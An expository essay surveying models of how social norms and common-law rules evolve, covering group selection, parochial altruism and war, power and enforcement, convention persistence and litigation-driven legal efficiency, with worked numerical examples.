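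Imitators can still choose badly. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares some cultural transmission to a virus, because a trait that people learn from one another can spread regardless of its effect on their well-being. Even when people correctly judge which group is better off, that group may live partly at the expense of others.

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, show how this can happen with reputations. People in their model can give up some of their payoff to give someone else a larger benefit. They help only those whom their own group considers good, and groups differ in how they judge. From time to time, a person compares their payoff with someone else's and may move to that person's group. The most successful way of judging is "Stern Judging", which gives people a bad reputation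 for helping someone with a bad reputation and a good one for refusing.

With two groups of equal size, the first group grows if this sum is positive:

(*b* − *c*) × (how much more often its members help one another than members of the second group do) + (*b* + *c*) × (how much more often it receives help from the second group than it gives)

Help within a group adds *b* − *c* to the group's earnings. Help from an outsider changes the difference between the two groups' earnings by *b* + *c*, because one group gains *b* while the other loses *c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, these amounts are 2 and 4. By this formula, a group whose members help one another 70% of the time would outgrow a group whose members do so 90% of the time, if the first group received help from the second 60% of the time and gave it 40% of the time. A norm can therefore win by attracting more help from outsiders than its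 followers give them, even though nobody fights and everyone chooses freely where to live.

### Altruism and war

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated groups that compete by fighting, to examine whether parochial altruism could have evolved among early human foragers. Parochial altruism is the readiness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. The simulation has 20 groups with 26 members of each generation, and people inherit two traits from their parents. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the group to share equally, so an altruist's own share is less than 0.001. Tolerant people gain from dealing with tolerant people in other groups, while parochial people are hostile to outsiders and gain nothing from them.

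If *a* is the share of altruists in a person's own group and *t* is the share of tolerant people in the other group, the payoffs are:

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0.02*a* − 0.01 | 0.02*a* − 0.01 + 0.026*t* |
| Not an altruist | 0.02*a* | 0.02*a* + 0.026*t* |

Within a group, tolerant people who are not altruists do best, so altruism and hostility are both disadvantages. When two groups meet as enemies, they lose the gains from dealing with each other (0.026*t*).

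Each generation, every group meets another. The chance that they meet peacefully is the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant people, so groups that are 90% and 80% tolerant meet peacefully 72% of the time. Only parochial altruists fight, since the other hostile people will not risk their lives for the group. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If those shares are 70% and 50%, one hostile meeting in five becomes a war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' children take their places. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.

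Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread without the other. Tolerant altruists do not fight, and hostile people who are not altruists only forgo the benefits of trade. Together, the traits can spread through war. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists, who have both traits, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War then killed 3.6% of the population each generation, less than a third of the figure that Choi and Bowles cite for early human societies. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and could also switch back.

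People in the peaceful state are better off by the model's own payoffs. Altruists and parochial people each make up about 15% of the population in the peaceful state and about 85% in the warlike one. With these shares and the frequency of hostile meetings, the payoff table gives an average of about 0.016 per person in the peaceful state and 0.009 in the warlike one, before counting deaths. The higher payoff does not protect the peaceful state. Choi and Bowles hold each group's size fixed except when one group conquers another's land, so a group can grow relative to its neighbours by winning wars but not by having higher payoffs.

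The model shows what could have happened under these assumptions. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They also say the model would need to include cultural learning to apply to people today, since teaching and experience can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. In five new studies with 1,121 participants, they tested whether the model might still describe preferences that people acquire during their lives. They measured altruism by asking participants to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by asking them to divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.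 Earlier researchers had inferred parochialism from how much people gave up for members of their own group and for outsiders, but selfish people give nothing to either and so look unprejudiced on that measure.

In one study, 193 fans of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could keep their money or put it into a pool that benefited fans of their own club and harmed fans of the other. Altruism and parochialism each predicted larger contributions, as the model assumes, although together with age and gender they explained only about 12% of the variation.

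But among the fans, and among students in another study, the more altruistic people tended to be less parochial. Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements showed someone who was generous and treated both groups alike, whereas such tolerant altruists are always rare in Choi and Bowles's simulation. Only 14% showed someone who was generous and mildly favoured their own group. These results show that generosity need not come with hostility, but they don't refute the model, because choices about small sums of money are a weak test of a theory about war. Böhm and colleagues also found that people's parochialism varied from one outgroup to another, whereas the model treats it as a single trait.

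### Migration, local competition and self-interest

Migration makes groups more alike, which weakens selection between them. If a quarter of the people in each canal village move to the other before the next generation, the shares of followers change from 80% and 20% to 65% and 35%. The covariance between villages drops from 0.036 to 0.009, while the loss within them grows to about 0.023. The overall share of followers then falls to 48.9%. With these payoffs, the rule spreads only if the villages' shares of followers are further apart than about 72% and 28%.

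For this reason, Smith thinks selection between groups is unlikely to have had much effect on human genes. Defenders of cultural group selection reply that learned behaviour is different, because newcomers keep their genes but can adopt the local rule, and have good reason to if their neighbours punish outsiders' habits. If newcomers did adopt it, the villages would return to 80% and 20% after each exchange. This also answers part of Steele's objection that groups mix too much to compete as organisms do, but only if newcomers adopt the village's rule faster than they change it.

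Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated groups of 16 in which half the members moved away every generation. If the norm placed a high value on punishing defectors, an inherited willingness to follow norms could still evolve, and over 80% of people then cooperated. Placing a high value on cooperation itself often backfired. With the highest possible value on cooperation and a middling value on punishment, only about 3% cooperated. Conformity did not evolve for the sake of cooperation, but it could help cooperation if people already conformed for other reasons. Kido and Takezawa fixed the norms in advance, and these encouraged only cooperation and punishment. Their simulation shows how people could come to follow helpful norms, but leaves open whether competition would favour helpful norms over harmful ones.

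Selection between groups can also fail when the competing groups are too similar. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain this as a "cancellation effect", which biologists first studied among relatives. If I help my neighbour raise more children, and those children crowd out the children of other neighbours who are just as likely to share my helpful trait, the trait becomes no more common. The same can happen to whole groups. A village that keeps its canals clear may have more children, but if those children can settle only in villages that already do the same, the rule does not spread.

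Akdeniz and van Veelen think this makes it harder for costly cooperation to evolve through group selection, but not impossible. It depends on groups competing with others that differ from them more than their own members differ from one another. War can bring this about. In Choi and Bowles's model, evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so groups with many parochial altruists mostly fight, and replace, groups with fewer. This explains how costly cooperation can evolve through group selection, but it relies on conquest, which need not favour rules that are good for people.

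Some critics doubt that competition between groups is needed to explain why people follow rules that require personal sacrifice. Akdeniz and van Veelen propose commitment as an alternative explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Refusing a small offer costs money, but a person known to refuse such offers will receive better ones. This commitment can therefore gain a person more money than it loses, even without group selection. It need not benefit anyone else, since it may only get that person a larger share of the same sum. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that commitments that harm the common good can also evolve.

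Norms may also influence behaviour less than the theory assumes, because people can ignore a norm they profess. Smith gives the example of Mukogodo parents in Kenya, who say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from higher-status neighbours, but invest more in daughters, who have better marriage prospects. Another view is that people enforce the rules that serve them personally.

Boyd replies that self-interest keeps people following whichever rule their group has, while competition between groups determines which rules spread. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, also accept that selfish motives and small-scale cooperation are part of the explanation. Boyd's reply is sound if groups arrive at their rules largely by chance, but weaker if people redesign their rules in their own interest, as Smith believes.

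Smith expects such rules to often help the whole group, because members share the group's fate, especially in a conflict with other groups. By the same reasoning, members who can prosper at the expense of the rest have less reason to want such rules.

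## Models of power, resistance and habit inside a group

Models of competition between groups often assume that every member loses the same amount by punishing a rule-breaker. In actual groups, some people, such as a chief with armed followers, lose little by punishing, while others can hardly punish at all. If the chief decides which rules to enforce, his choice may depend more on what helps him than on what helps the group.

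Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, develop this idea as the self-interested enforcement hypothesis. They assume that people can roughly tell how others' conduct affects them, prefer conduct that benefits them, and try to bring it about through reward, punishment or deception. Because some people are better at this than others, they expect rules to favour whoever can enforce their wishes. They expect rules to benefit the whole group when many people share this power, or when the powerful want much the same things as everyone else.

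Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so in their account competition between groups has to separate useful rules from useless ones. Singh and colleagues think that self-interest does much of this sorting earlier, within each group. The iron-hat rule, for example, would be hard to enforce if the strongest man in the village hated wearing the hat and the others were afraid to punish him.

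### Who enforces the rules

One of their clearest cases comes from the anthropologist Edmund Leach, who studied the Kachin of highland Burma. Some Kachin villages regarded one another as equals. Villagers there owed their headman no tribute, and compensation for an offence did not depend on anyone's rank. Elsewhere, a single chief ruled a network of villages whose families differed in rank. Villagers unrelated to the chief had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and an offence against a high-ranking person required more compensation.

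Irving Goldman's comparison of 19 Polynesian societies shows a similar pattern. Chiefs rarely used force in societies like that of the Maori, where differences in power were small, but rulers in Tonga and Tahiti often punished their own people harshly. Rules in societies like these two gave more food to chiefs and gentry, took property rights away from commoners, and provided for human sacrifice.

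These comparisons support the hypothesis, but they don't show whether power shaped the rules or the rules created the power. A rule that gives a chief hind legs, for example, also lets him feed more followers. Singh and colleagues accept that rules can change who has power, so cases in which power shifted first are more useful. Among the Suri of East Africa, the rules of social order enforced by older men broke down after young men acquired guns and wealth. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the rules that limited warfare decayed in the 1990s when young men got shotguns and M16 rifles, although Enga leaders later seemed to be restoring order. In both cases, more people gained the means of violence, and rules that had kept the peace weakened.

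Where people are about equally powerful and depend on one another, the hypothesis predicts rules that serve them all. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, had been overfishing and quarrelling. Over ten years, they worked out a system that assigned fishing spots at random and regularly rotated the boats among them. Anyone who broke the rules had to face the others in the coffee house, and occasionally received threats.

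A merchant ship's captain worked for its owner and could lawfully use force on the crew, and the ship's rules favoured captains. Pirates owned their ship together and no law backed their captain, so they had more democratic rules and shared the loot. This equality was good for the pirates, but it didn't protect the people they robbed, who had no share in that power.

Powerful people can also make rules that help others. When a man took another man's horse without asking, the chiefs of the Cheyenne in North America settled the quarrel, then banned such borrowing and made whipping the punishment. A ruler's rules should help others more when his interests overlap more with theirs. The Inca made their subjects take turns working for the state. This labour supported priests and the king, but it also built towns and ran a postal service. Spanish colonial rulers expanded the system, making communities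 send a seventh of their adult men to silver and mercury mines, and the revenue went to the Spanish crown.

Self-interested enforcement also affects which rules groups copy from one another. After the American Civil War and Reconstruction, Southern legislatures borrowed racial segregation laws from neighbouring states. These laws spread by imitation, as useful rules do in Boyd and Richerson's model, but the people they harmed did not choose what to copy. Enforcers can also block useful rules. Peter the Great tried to bring European methods of administration to Russia, but many of his reforms failed because they offered little to the provincial officials who had to carry them out.

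A group that serves only its rulers may eventually lose to a rival. In Sierra Leone, two successive leaders taxed people so heavily that they had less reason to produce, and schools and roads fell apart. One of them feared an uprising and also replaced the army with private units loyal to himself. When rebels crossed the border from Liberia in 1991, the state could not resist them. Competition did work against bad rules here, but only after the population had suffered under them for years.

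The main weakness of the hypothesis is that it can explain almost any rule after the fact. One can attribute a rule that favours the chief to his power, and a rule that favours everyone to overlapping interests. A proper test has to measure power and interests separately from the rules, as Goldman did when he recorded how often chiefs used force. Most of the other cases only illustrate the hypothesis, and a critic could probably find others that count against it.

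Diehl and Preisendörfer (2025), in *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies*, argue more modestly that efficiency matters but cannot by itself explain which ways of dividing up work prevail, and that norms and power also play a part. People often cannot agree on what is efficient. Firing workers in a recession, for instance, saves money at once but may prove expensive if demand recovers and the experienced workers refuse to come back.

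### What resistance removes

People with little power can still make a rule not worth keeping. Suppose a ruler gains 100 from a rule and each of 50 subjects loses 3. The subjects lose 150 in total, so the net loss is 50. If each subject would lose 4 by resisting effectively, they are better off putting up with the rule, and it stands. If organising reduces that loss to 2, resistance is worthwhile and the rule falls, even though it is no more harmful than before.

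The outcome depends on how much a rule takes from each subject compared with how much the subject would lose by resisting. This comparison has little to do with net harm, as two other rules show. One gives the ruler only 10 and takes 1.5 from each subject. The other takes 3 from each subject for a dam that is worth 200 to people downstream.

| Rule | Gain to others | Total cost to subjects | Net effect | If resistance costs 4 each | If resistance costs 2 each |
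|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100 | 150 | −50 | stands | falls |
| Small, wasteful levy | 10 | 75 | −65 | stands | stands |
| Dam | 200 | 150 | +50 | stands | falls |

Once the subjects organise, they get rid of the dam, which does more good than harm, and keep the wasteful levy, which is the worst of the three. The people downstream could save the dam by compensating the subjects, but only if the two groups can agree on terms.

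Resistance may still fail even when each resister loses little by it, because it is a social dilemma. If all 50 subjects resist and each loses 2 by doing so, each still comes out ahead by 1. A subject who stays at home while the others resist gains 3. Organisers therefore have to keep the loss from resisting small and also stop people from leaving resistance to others.

The ruler can also respond to discontent, and in this example the price of guards determines whether he chooses reform or repression. Suppose he could halve the original levy, so that he gets 50 and each subject pays 1.5, which is no longer worth resisting. Railton's feedback argument relies on this kind of concession. But if the ruler can instead spend 40 on guards and raise what a subject loses by resisting back to 4, he keeps 60 and has no reason to concede. The net loss then grows from 50 to 90. If the guards cost 60,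 he keeps only 40 and does better to concede.

Rulers can also keep resistance difficult by preventing people from meeting. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that Tsar Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph I of Austria-Hungary blocked factories and railways because industry would have brought peasants together in towns, where they could organise more easily.

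Some kinds of resistance need no organisation. Diehl and Preisendörfer report that workers on car assembly lines often stayed away or quit, and that this was one reason carmakers have given them more varied jobs since the 1980s. Each worker could leave without waiting for the others, and replacing those who left cost the firm money.

### How a worse convention can outlast a better one

Some bad rules last even though nobody powerful benefits from them. Suppose ten farmers work in changing pairs, and each either shares his tools (A) or keeps them to himself (B). One farmer's payoffs are:

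| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses A | 5 | 0 |
| He chooses B | 4 | 3 |

Two farmers who share their tools get 5 each, and two who keep their tools to themselves get 3 each, so everyone would be better off if all of them shared. But a farmer who shares with someone who doesn't gets nothing, while the other man borrows his tools and gets 4. If a fraction *p* of the village shares, sharing earns 5*p* on average and keeping earns 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*. Sharing therefore earns more only if more than three quarters of the village does it. Both customs are equilibria, but sharing is much easier to upset.

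Suppose each of the ten farmers does whatever would have left him better off given last year's mix of choices, but has a 10% chance of doing the opposite, by mistake or as an experiment. If the custom is to share tools, it ends when three farmers deviate in the same year, because only 70% then share. At least three deviate in about 7% of years, so sharing lasts 14 years on average. If the custom is for farmers to keep their tools to themselves, eight have to deviate in the same year to end it, which happens about once in 2.7 million years. The village therefore spends almost all its time with the worse custom, in which farmers don't share.

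The economist H. Peyton Young analysed processes of this kind in 1993. He called a convention "stochastically stable" if it remains common in the long run as mistakes become ever rarer. In this village, keeping tools is stochastically stable and sharing is not, because it takes fewer mistakes to leave sharing than to reach it.

Random mistakes can favour the better convention, but only if it is good enough to make up for the risk of following it alone. If two farmers who share earned 8 each instead of 5, sharing would be the better choice once more than three sevenths of the village shared, and it would become the stochastically stable custom. With the other payoffs unchanged, sharing is stochastically stable whenever two farmers who share earn more than 7 each, which is over twice what they earn when everyone keeps their tools.

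The long-run outcome may also take too long to arrive to matter. In a village of 100 farmers, at least 26 would have to make a mistake in the same year to end sharing, and the custom would last over 200,000 years on average. In large groups, a group's history may therefore matter more than which custom is stochastically stable, unless people deal mostly with a few neighbours or make the same mistakes together. People can also change customs on purpose. Eight of the ten farmers could agree to start sharing on the same day, much as Chinese families pledged together to give up footbinding.

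### Inferior and unequal conventions

Belloc and Bowles (2013), in *The persistence of inferior cultural-institutional conventions*, study cases in which customs and contracts support each other. Where people expected subordination, serfs and lords each did best by keeping to their role. They note that populations with different recent histories could settle into different arrangements, as when free cities existed alongside feudal manors in Germany from the thirteenth to the fifteenth century.

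In their model, people adjust their norms and contracts one by one and no elite imposes anything, but an arrangement that is worse for everyone can last a long time. A bad rule's survival is therefore not enough to show that someone powerful wanted it, though a reader of Singh and colleagues might suspect that someone did.

Belloc and Bowles find that bad arrangements last longer when people are more rational and individualistic. This may be because such people are less likely to stumble on a better arrangement. If the farmers chose the less profitable option only 5% of the time instead of 10%, they would earn more in a typical year, but the average wait for a switch to sharing would rise from 2.7 million years to over 600 million.

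Belloc and Bowles also find that an inferior arrangement persists more strongly the more inferior it is. This surprising result does not hold in every model. If farmers earned 2 instead of 3 when they all kept their tools, sharing would become the better choice once two thirds of the village shared, instead of three quarters, so the worse custom would be easier to leave.

Trade may not remove differences between countries' norms and contracts. Belloc and Bowles (2017) argue in *Persistence and Change in Culture and Institutions* that different goods suit different kinds of contract, so countries can gain by specialising in the goods that suit their own norms and contracts. A country may then have less reason to adopt its neighbour's rules than if both made the same goods.

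A convention can also last when it is bad for only some of the people who follow it. Bowles (2017) surveys how formal and informal institutions affect inequality and may together keep harmful arrangements in place. Suppose, for example, that landlords and tenants divide harvests of 10 sacks. Under one custom each side gets 5 sacks, and under another the landlord gets 8 and the tenant 2. If a landlord and a tenant insist on different customs, the grain rots while they quarrel and both get nothing.

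Where the custom gives tenants 2 sacks, a tenant who demands 5 ends up with none, so he takes the 2. Landlords would give in only if more than about 62% of tenants demanded 5. Under the equal custom, tenants would accept 2 sacks only if more than about 71% of landlords insisted on 8. The equal custom can still be easier to overturn if there are far fewer landlords than tenants. Suppose there are 10 landlords and 100 tenants, and people break with custom only to demand more for themselves. It then takes 8 landlords to overturn the equal custom and 62 tenants to overturn the unequal one. Eight people are far more likely than 62 to make the same demand by chance in the same year, and they would also find it easier to arrange a meeting.

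If mistakes were random, the equal custom would do better. If three landlords offered half by accident, it would be worthwhile for tenants to insist on half. How long inequality lasts in such models therefore depends on why people break with custom, as well as on what they earn by following it.

### Norms as habits

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) explain behaviour without payoffs. They suggest that people mostly act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. People answer from memory and habit, much as a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) continues a sentence by following learned patterns. Approval and disapproval are habits too. When someone frowns at a man who wears red to a funeral, bystanders learn that wearing red there is wrong and that frowning is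 the right response.

Once enough people have learned the same pattern, each of them keeps it going for the others. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that groups will tend to keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them. They think that norms people follow but don't put into words change through repetition, not reflection, so a good argument against such a norm has no more effect than a bad one. Leaders can change a written law more directly, but changing an established norm usually takes many people acting together.

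On this account, norms need not be fair or efficient, and the way they arise and persist puts "little constraint on their content". But Leibo and colleagues think norms that are critical to cooperation are probably not arbitrary, and they accept that a norm's usefulness can affect whether it lasts.

Habit can preserve useful knowledge. The Hadza of Tanzania make bows that work well enough to provide most of the meat in their diet. Researchers found that expert bow makers did not know some of the design's trade-offs, and that most of those they interviewed gave answers such as "it is the Hadza way". But a hunter soon notices if his bow is bad, whereas a mourner who wears the wrong colour learns only that other people disapprove, which doesn't show whether the rule does any good. Habit probably preserves good rules more reliably when bad ones have quick and visible effects.

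Singh and colleagues disagree that the content of norms is so arbitrary. If people enforced norms only out of habit, we would have no reason to expect the rules of powerful chiefs to favour chiefs, as they did in Tonga and Tahiti. But Leibo and colleagues list entrenched power among the reasons norms persist, so the two views partly overlap. Habit may explain why people keep enforcing a rule, while power explains why the rule favours some people over others. Neither habit nor power gives us much reason to expect the rule to be good for everyone.

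### Norms of distrust

In *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026) model a habit of mind that looks harmful, the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss. In most of the models above, people choose how to act in a fixed game. In this model, they also come to treat their interactions as one kind of game or another. For example, colleagues may see promotion as a fight for a few places or as something that follows when the whole team does well.

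Mengesha and colleagues combine a mathematical analysis with simulations of 200 people who meet in pairs for 200 rounds. The people differ in how reliably they choose the better option and in how they feel about risks and losses. In the analysis, people who don't mind risk settle into games where both sides gain by coordinating. People who dislike risk settle into games where nobody cooperates, because they prefer norms that protect them whatever the other person does. If they also mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, they settle into the coordination games instead.

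In the simulations, average income was highest when people were moderately rational. Mengesha and colleagues measured welfare as average recent income with a deduction for inequality. One cluster of simulations had mainly zero-sum norms, yet its welfare was about as high as in the cluster with the most rational people. So low-trust norms can yield high welfare in this model, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that distrust may sometimes suit a risky environment. If so, persuading people to trust one another would achieve little while the risks remained, because the first to cooperate would be exploited. Mengesha and colleagues expect insurance and safety nets to work better, but have not tested this.

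The welfare result is fragile. The way the model scales payoffs accounted for over 90% of the variation in income between simulations, far more than people's attitudes to risk or loss. People in the model also meet only in pairs, so their distrust cannot harm anyone outside the pair, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The model therefore leaves out shared projects, such as clearing canals or paying into a common fund, which distrust would be most likely to ruin.

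## Models of law shaped by lawsuits

Where courts work, people harmed by a rule can sue, which is usually safer than rebelling. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a lawsuit can also change the rule, because a higher court's decision becomes a precedent that later judges normally follow. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest argued in separate articles that this process favours efficient rules, meaning those that minimise total costs, whoever bears them.

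The legal scholar Richard Posner had already claimed that the common law was largely efficient because judges preferred efficient rules. Rubin and Priest wanted an explanation that would work even if judges did not care about efficiency. Like Hayek's theory, theirs does not require anyone to aim at good rules.

### Two reasons to go to court

Trials are expensive, so people settle most disputes. Rubin and Priest give different reasons why disputes over inefficient rules should reach a judge more often.

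In Rubin's model, the parties care about future disputes. Suppose barges often damage docks. Over the coming years, a barge company could prevent its share of the damage by spending 100 on training its crews, and a dock company could prevent its share by spending 30 on padding. The law makes barge companies liable, which is inefficient because padding costs less than training. A barge company cannot negotiate a different arrangement in advance, because it doesn't know whose dock it will hit next.

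If a trial gives the barge company an even chance of overturning the rule, its expected gain is 50, and the dock company's expected loss is 15. (The damage already done makes no difference, since one side gains whatever the other loses.) If a trial costs each side 10, the barge company will accept no less than 40 to drop the case, but the dock company will pay no more than 25, so they go to trial. Under the opposite rule, a dock company that sued would expect to gain only 5 after costs, and the barge company would pay up to 60 to avoid the trial, so they settle and the efficient rule stands.

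Priest's litigants care only about the present case. He argues that inefficient rules cause greater losses, so the parties have more to fight over. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, sets out the standard model of when this leads to a trial. The parties cannot agree on a settlement if:

(plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins − defendant's estimate of the same chance) × damages > both sides' trial costs combined

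Suppose the plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, the defendant thinks she has a 50% chance, and a trial would cost them 20,000 dollars in total. If the damages are 60,000 dollars, their estimates of the expected award differ by 12,000 dollars, which is less than the cost of a trial, so they can settle. If the damages are 200,000 dollars, the estimates differ by 40,000 dollars and they go to trial. If inefficient rules lead to larger claims, more disputes over those rules will go to trial, and judges will have more opportunities to replace them.

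### How far lawsuits improve the law

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people challenge 10% of efficient rules and 30% of inefficient ones in each period, and judges replace a challenged rule half the time, whatever its merits. Each period, they then replace 5% of efficient rules with inefficient ones and 15% of inefficient rules with efficient ones. In the long run, 75% of rules are efficient. In a legal system with 100 rules, the share then stays at 75% because 5% of the 75 efficient rules and 15% of the 25 inefficient ones are both 3.75 rules, so equal numbers change in each direction.

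If all rules started out inefficient, half would be efficient after five periods. If judges replaced only one challenged rule in 20, the long-run share of efficient rules would still be 75%, but only 14% would be efficient after ten periods.

Priest thought his argument would hold even if judges were biased against efficiency. In this example, it holds if the bias is not too strong. If judges replaced 60% of the efficient rules that came before them and only 30% of the inefficient ones, 60% of rules would still be efficient in the long run. Efficient rules would become a minority only if judges were more than three times as likely to replace an efficient rule that came before them as an inefficient one.

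Cooter and Kornhauser (1980), in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*, modelled a process of this kind mathematically. They found that the law generally settles into a mixture of efficient and inefficient rules, even if judges are unbiased. This is because people may challenge efficient rules too, and a judge who is indifferent to efficiency may replace them with worse ones. In their model, the law would become fully efficient only if efficient rules never lost in court.

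Rules also affect one another. Yee's *Introduction to Spin & Lattice Models in the Social Sciences* describes a simulation in which people always challenge the least efficient precedent and the court replaces it with a random one. If precedents are independent, courts keep replacing the bad ones until nearly all are highly efficient. But in the full model, each ruling also randomly changes the efficiency of two neighbouring precedents, much as a new traffic law can change what counts as careful driving. Replacing a bad precedent can therefore make good ones nearby less efficient, and the law never becomes fully efficient. Long quiet periods alternate with bursts of litigation.

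### How precedent can protect bad rules

The two-state example assumes that judges ignore how often earlier courts have upheld a rule. *Adjudication as a Private Good* (Landes and Posner, 1978) argues that precedent can reverse both Rubin's result and Priest's.

In Rubin's model, one successful challenge replaces an inefficient rule completely. Landes and Posner assume that each decision shifts the balance of precedents only slightly. Where most precedents favour an inefficient rule, another case will probably strengthen it and raise the parties' combined future costs. Parties with equal interests in the future are therefore better off settling. They go to court mainly where the law is already efficient, and inefficient rules may last because few people challenge them in court.

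In Priest's model, litigants ignore the future and keep suing over inefficient rules. But if courts usually follow precedent, most of these cases add precedents in favour of the rule, so frequent challenges can entrench a bad rule. Suppose six decisions support a bad rule and four go against it. One more contrary decision makes it six to five. After many more lawsuits the count might be 60 to 40, and one contrary decision would hardly matter.

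How well lawsuits select rules therefore depends on how readily courts abandon precedent. Landes and Posner still thought that many areas of judge-made law were efficient, and they called their finding "disappointing" because it left that efficiency unexplained. They may have overestimated how much of this law is efficient. *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* (2019) argues that the law on torts, bankruptcy, patents and corporations has not generally become more efficient, and that only antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, suggests that an efficient common law is possible.

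### Litigants who keep coming back

Rubin (1982) stresses in *Common Law and Statute Law* that his argument works only if both sides have a substantial interest in future cases. Car insurers do, because a company that insures the injured driver in one case may insure the driver at fault in another. If neither side has such an interest, neither has a reason to litigate for a better precedent, and the rule stays as it is.

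If only one side has a lasting interest, the law comes to favour that side, whether or not this is efficient. A company that expects hundreds of similar disputes can spend more on lawyers, wait for a case with favourable facts, and try again if it loses. Someone who expects only one such dispute has little reason to do any of this.

In the two-state example, suppose a well-funded interest dislikes the efficient rules and raises the rate of challenges to them from 10% to 40%, while people still challenge 30% of the inefficient rules. Judges are as indifferent as before, but 20% of efficient rules are now replaced by inefficient ones each period. Lawsuits now make the law worse, and only about 43% of rules are efficient in the long run.

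Rubin's example is the law of nuisance, which covers harms such as smoke and foul water. At the start of the nineteenth century, both sides in a nuisance case were usually landowners, and a victim could easily get a court order to stop the harm. By the end of the century, the polluters were mostly industrial firms with far more at stake than any one neighbour, and precedents had moved in the firms' favour. Rubin admits that this change may have been efficient, since people might have accepted the smoke in return for the benefits of industry. The example fits his theory about who wins, but it doesn't show whether the law got worse.

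Neighbours could match a firm's spending if they sued together, but common-law courts long disliked such class actions. Rubin explains this by the same mechanism, since no single litigant had enough at stake to keep fighting for the right of large groups to sue. Unequal stakes can thus shape the rules about who may sue, and those rules help to preserve the inequality.

Rubin thinks cities, literacy and telephones later made it easier to organise, so unions, business associations and other groups could both litigate and lobby. He believes this made judge-made law and legislation less efficient on balance, though he thinks environmental laws probably did more good than harm. Some groups, such as workers in one industry, can organise more easily than others, such as all the people who buy that industry's products. Rubin would expect efficient laws if every group could organise and inform itself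 without expense or effort, but he doesn't think that is realistic.

### Biased judges and rival courts

Judges may have strong views of their own. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) models judges who favour different sides, using the example of a dog that bites a man. Each dog has a score from 0 to 1 for aggressiveness, and each place has a score from 0 to 1 for how crowded it is. A leash is worth the trouble if the two scores add up to at least 1, so an efficient rule would hold an owner liable for leaving the dog off the leash in exactly those cases.

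The first judge hears only about the dog and makes owners liable if its aggressiveness is at least 0.5. If all combinations of aggressiveness and crowding scores are equally likely, this rule is wrong in 25% of cases. For example, it excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog on a packed playground and holds the owner of a fierce dog in an empty forest liable. A later judge can accept the precedent but add exceptions based on crowding. The best exceptions make owners of gentler dogs liable where the crowding score is at least 0.75 and excuse owners of fiercer dogs where it is below 0.25. The rule is then wrong in 12.5% of cases.

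A later judge with an extreme bias towards owners would instead use the same power to excuse all owners of gentler dogs, and owners of fiercer ones wherever the crowding score is below 0.5. The rule would still be wrong in 25% of cases, but every mistake would now favour owners.

Gennaioli and Shleifer find that judges' revisions of precedent improve the law on average if judges can make them easily. In their model, judges who favour owners are as likely to revise rules that favour victims as judges who favour victims are to revise rules that favour owners. These biases cancel out, and the law improves because the revised rules take more facts into account. Some disagreement helps, because a judge who is content with a precedent may not bother to refine it. But the law becomes fully efficient only if all judges are unbiased and willing to make changes, and if mistakes in either direction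 do society equal harm.

Two of the model's assumptions are important: even biased judges dislike making mistakes, and equal numbers of judges favour each side. If nearly all judges owned dogs, their biases would not cancel out. The improvement also comes from judges who deliberately refine the law, so the model offers little support for the idea that lawsuits alone select good rules.

Competition between courts could limit judges' freedom to rule as they like. Zywicki (2002) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* that Rubin and Priest concentrated on the litigants who demand rules and neglected the courts that supply them. In his account, English judges once had to compete with other courts, which gave them a reason to offer rules that litigants wanted.

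Landes and Posner describe how the royal courts gradually won business from medieval merchants' own courts by adopting many of the merchants' rules. English judges received part of their income from litigants' fees until 1825, so they may have had a financial motive to attract cases. They could not attract merchants simply by favouring plaintiffs, because a merchant who insisted on a biased court would soon have had nobody to trade with.

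This discipline works best for people who choose a court together before they quarrel, and does much less for strangers. Landes and Posner imagine a private judge who makes aircraft owners pay for all damage from sonic booms. If both sides had to agree on the judge, no aircraft owner would agree to appear before him, even if his rule was best for society.

### Efficient for whom?

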